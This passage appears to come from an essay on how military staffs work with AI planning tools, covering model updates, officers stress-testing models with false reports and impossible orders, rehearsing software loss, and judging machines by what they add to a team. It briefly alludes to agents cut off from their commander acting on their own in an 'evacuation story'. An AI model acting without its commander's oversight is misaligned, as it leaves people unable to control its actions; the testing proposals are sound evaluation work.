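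His most useful suggestion for handling updates is that units should use models they control. A headquarters that ran its own copy could keep the same version for a whole exercise season, or for a war, and change it when the staff had time to retrain. It would also keep that version's faults, and might face an enemy with a better one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the staff adds. In the invented example, freezing the old version would have preserved the team's 97%, but telling the officer about the change would have done as well or better.

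### Training proposals and the evidence for them

The proposals for training are mostly sensible, but almost nobody has measured whether they work. One is to have officers try to break the model in exercises by feeding it false reports, old images or impossible orders until it fails. This would show them far more errors in a day than they would see in months of ordinary use. The best evidence for this approach is the chess simulation, in which a manager that had learned when each player was stronger raised the team's score, but that manager was a program trained on thousands of positions. In the Maven exercises, soldiers discovered that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, but nobody compared them with soldiers who had not looked for faults. Officers who spend a week breaking a model might also learn to distrust its right answers, so a test would have to count both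 the wrong answers they accept and the right ones they reject.

Planning first without the machine has come closest to a proper test in medicine, where doctors did better when ChatGPT gave its diagnosis first than when they made their own first. The War College team that had to wait before consulting its software still deferred to a flawed plan. Neither case rules the method out as training. A staff that drew up its own plan once a week would keep its skills in use even if it let the software plan first during operations.

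Rehearsing the loss of the software has a similar purpose. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of staffs that do and don't practise this, but the Air Force's planning trials already include runs without the tools. Scoring the same crews on those runs every few months would show whether their unaided planning was getting worse. Nichols suggests the reverse exercise of cutting the agents off from their commander to see what they do. The evacuation story shows why this is worth doing before a mission.

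The last proposal is to train the model on commanders' choices, so that its recommendations reflect how they weigh risk. Officers would then not have to reject plans their general would never accept. But a model that imitates a commander will also copy the commander's mistakes, and the commander may leave the post just as the model has learned enough to be useful. Imitation also undermines the reason for having a team. In the earlier example of 100 targets, software that copied the staff perfectly would choose well in the same 70 cases, so the team could not get more than 70 right, however good its judgement.

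Ryseff argues for the opposite approach, which is to build machines that are good at what people are bad at. His example is a detector for hidden bombs. Suppose soldiers spot 70 out of 100. A detector trained on easy pictures might find 75, but if soldiers would have spotted 68 of those anyway, the team finds 77. A second detector that finds only 20, all of them among the 30 that soldiers miss, raises the team's total to 90. Someone who tested the detectors alone would choose the first, even though the second helps the team more. He therefore wants the military to judge machines by what they add to the team, and to put prototypes into exercises early so that people can start learning to work with them.

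The same measure would help with updates. A headquarters could keep a set of 50 past cases with known answers, chosen because earlier versions or officers got them wrong, and test each new version on them before it goes into service. Officers would then work through the set using the new version's recommendations. At two minutes a case, this would take each officer 100 minutes per update, or ten hours over a two-year posting with six versions. The officer who was still rejecting infrared weapons in cloud would learn of the mistake that afternoon. The set would need new cases regularly, because officers would remember the old ones and enemies would invent new tricks. It also could not reveal a fault that nobody had yet seen.
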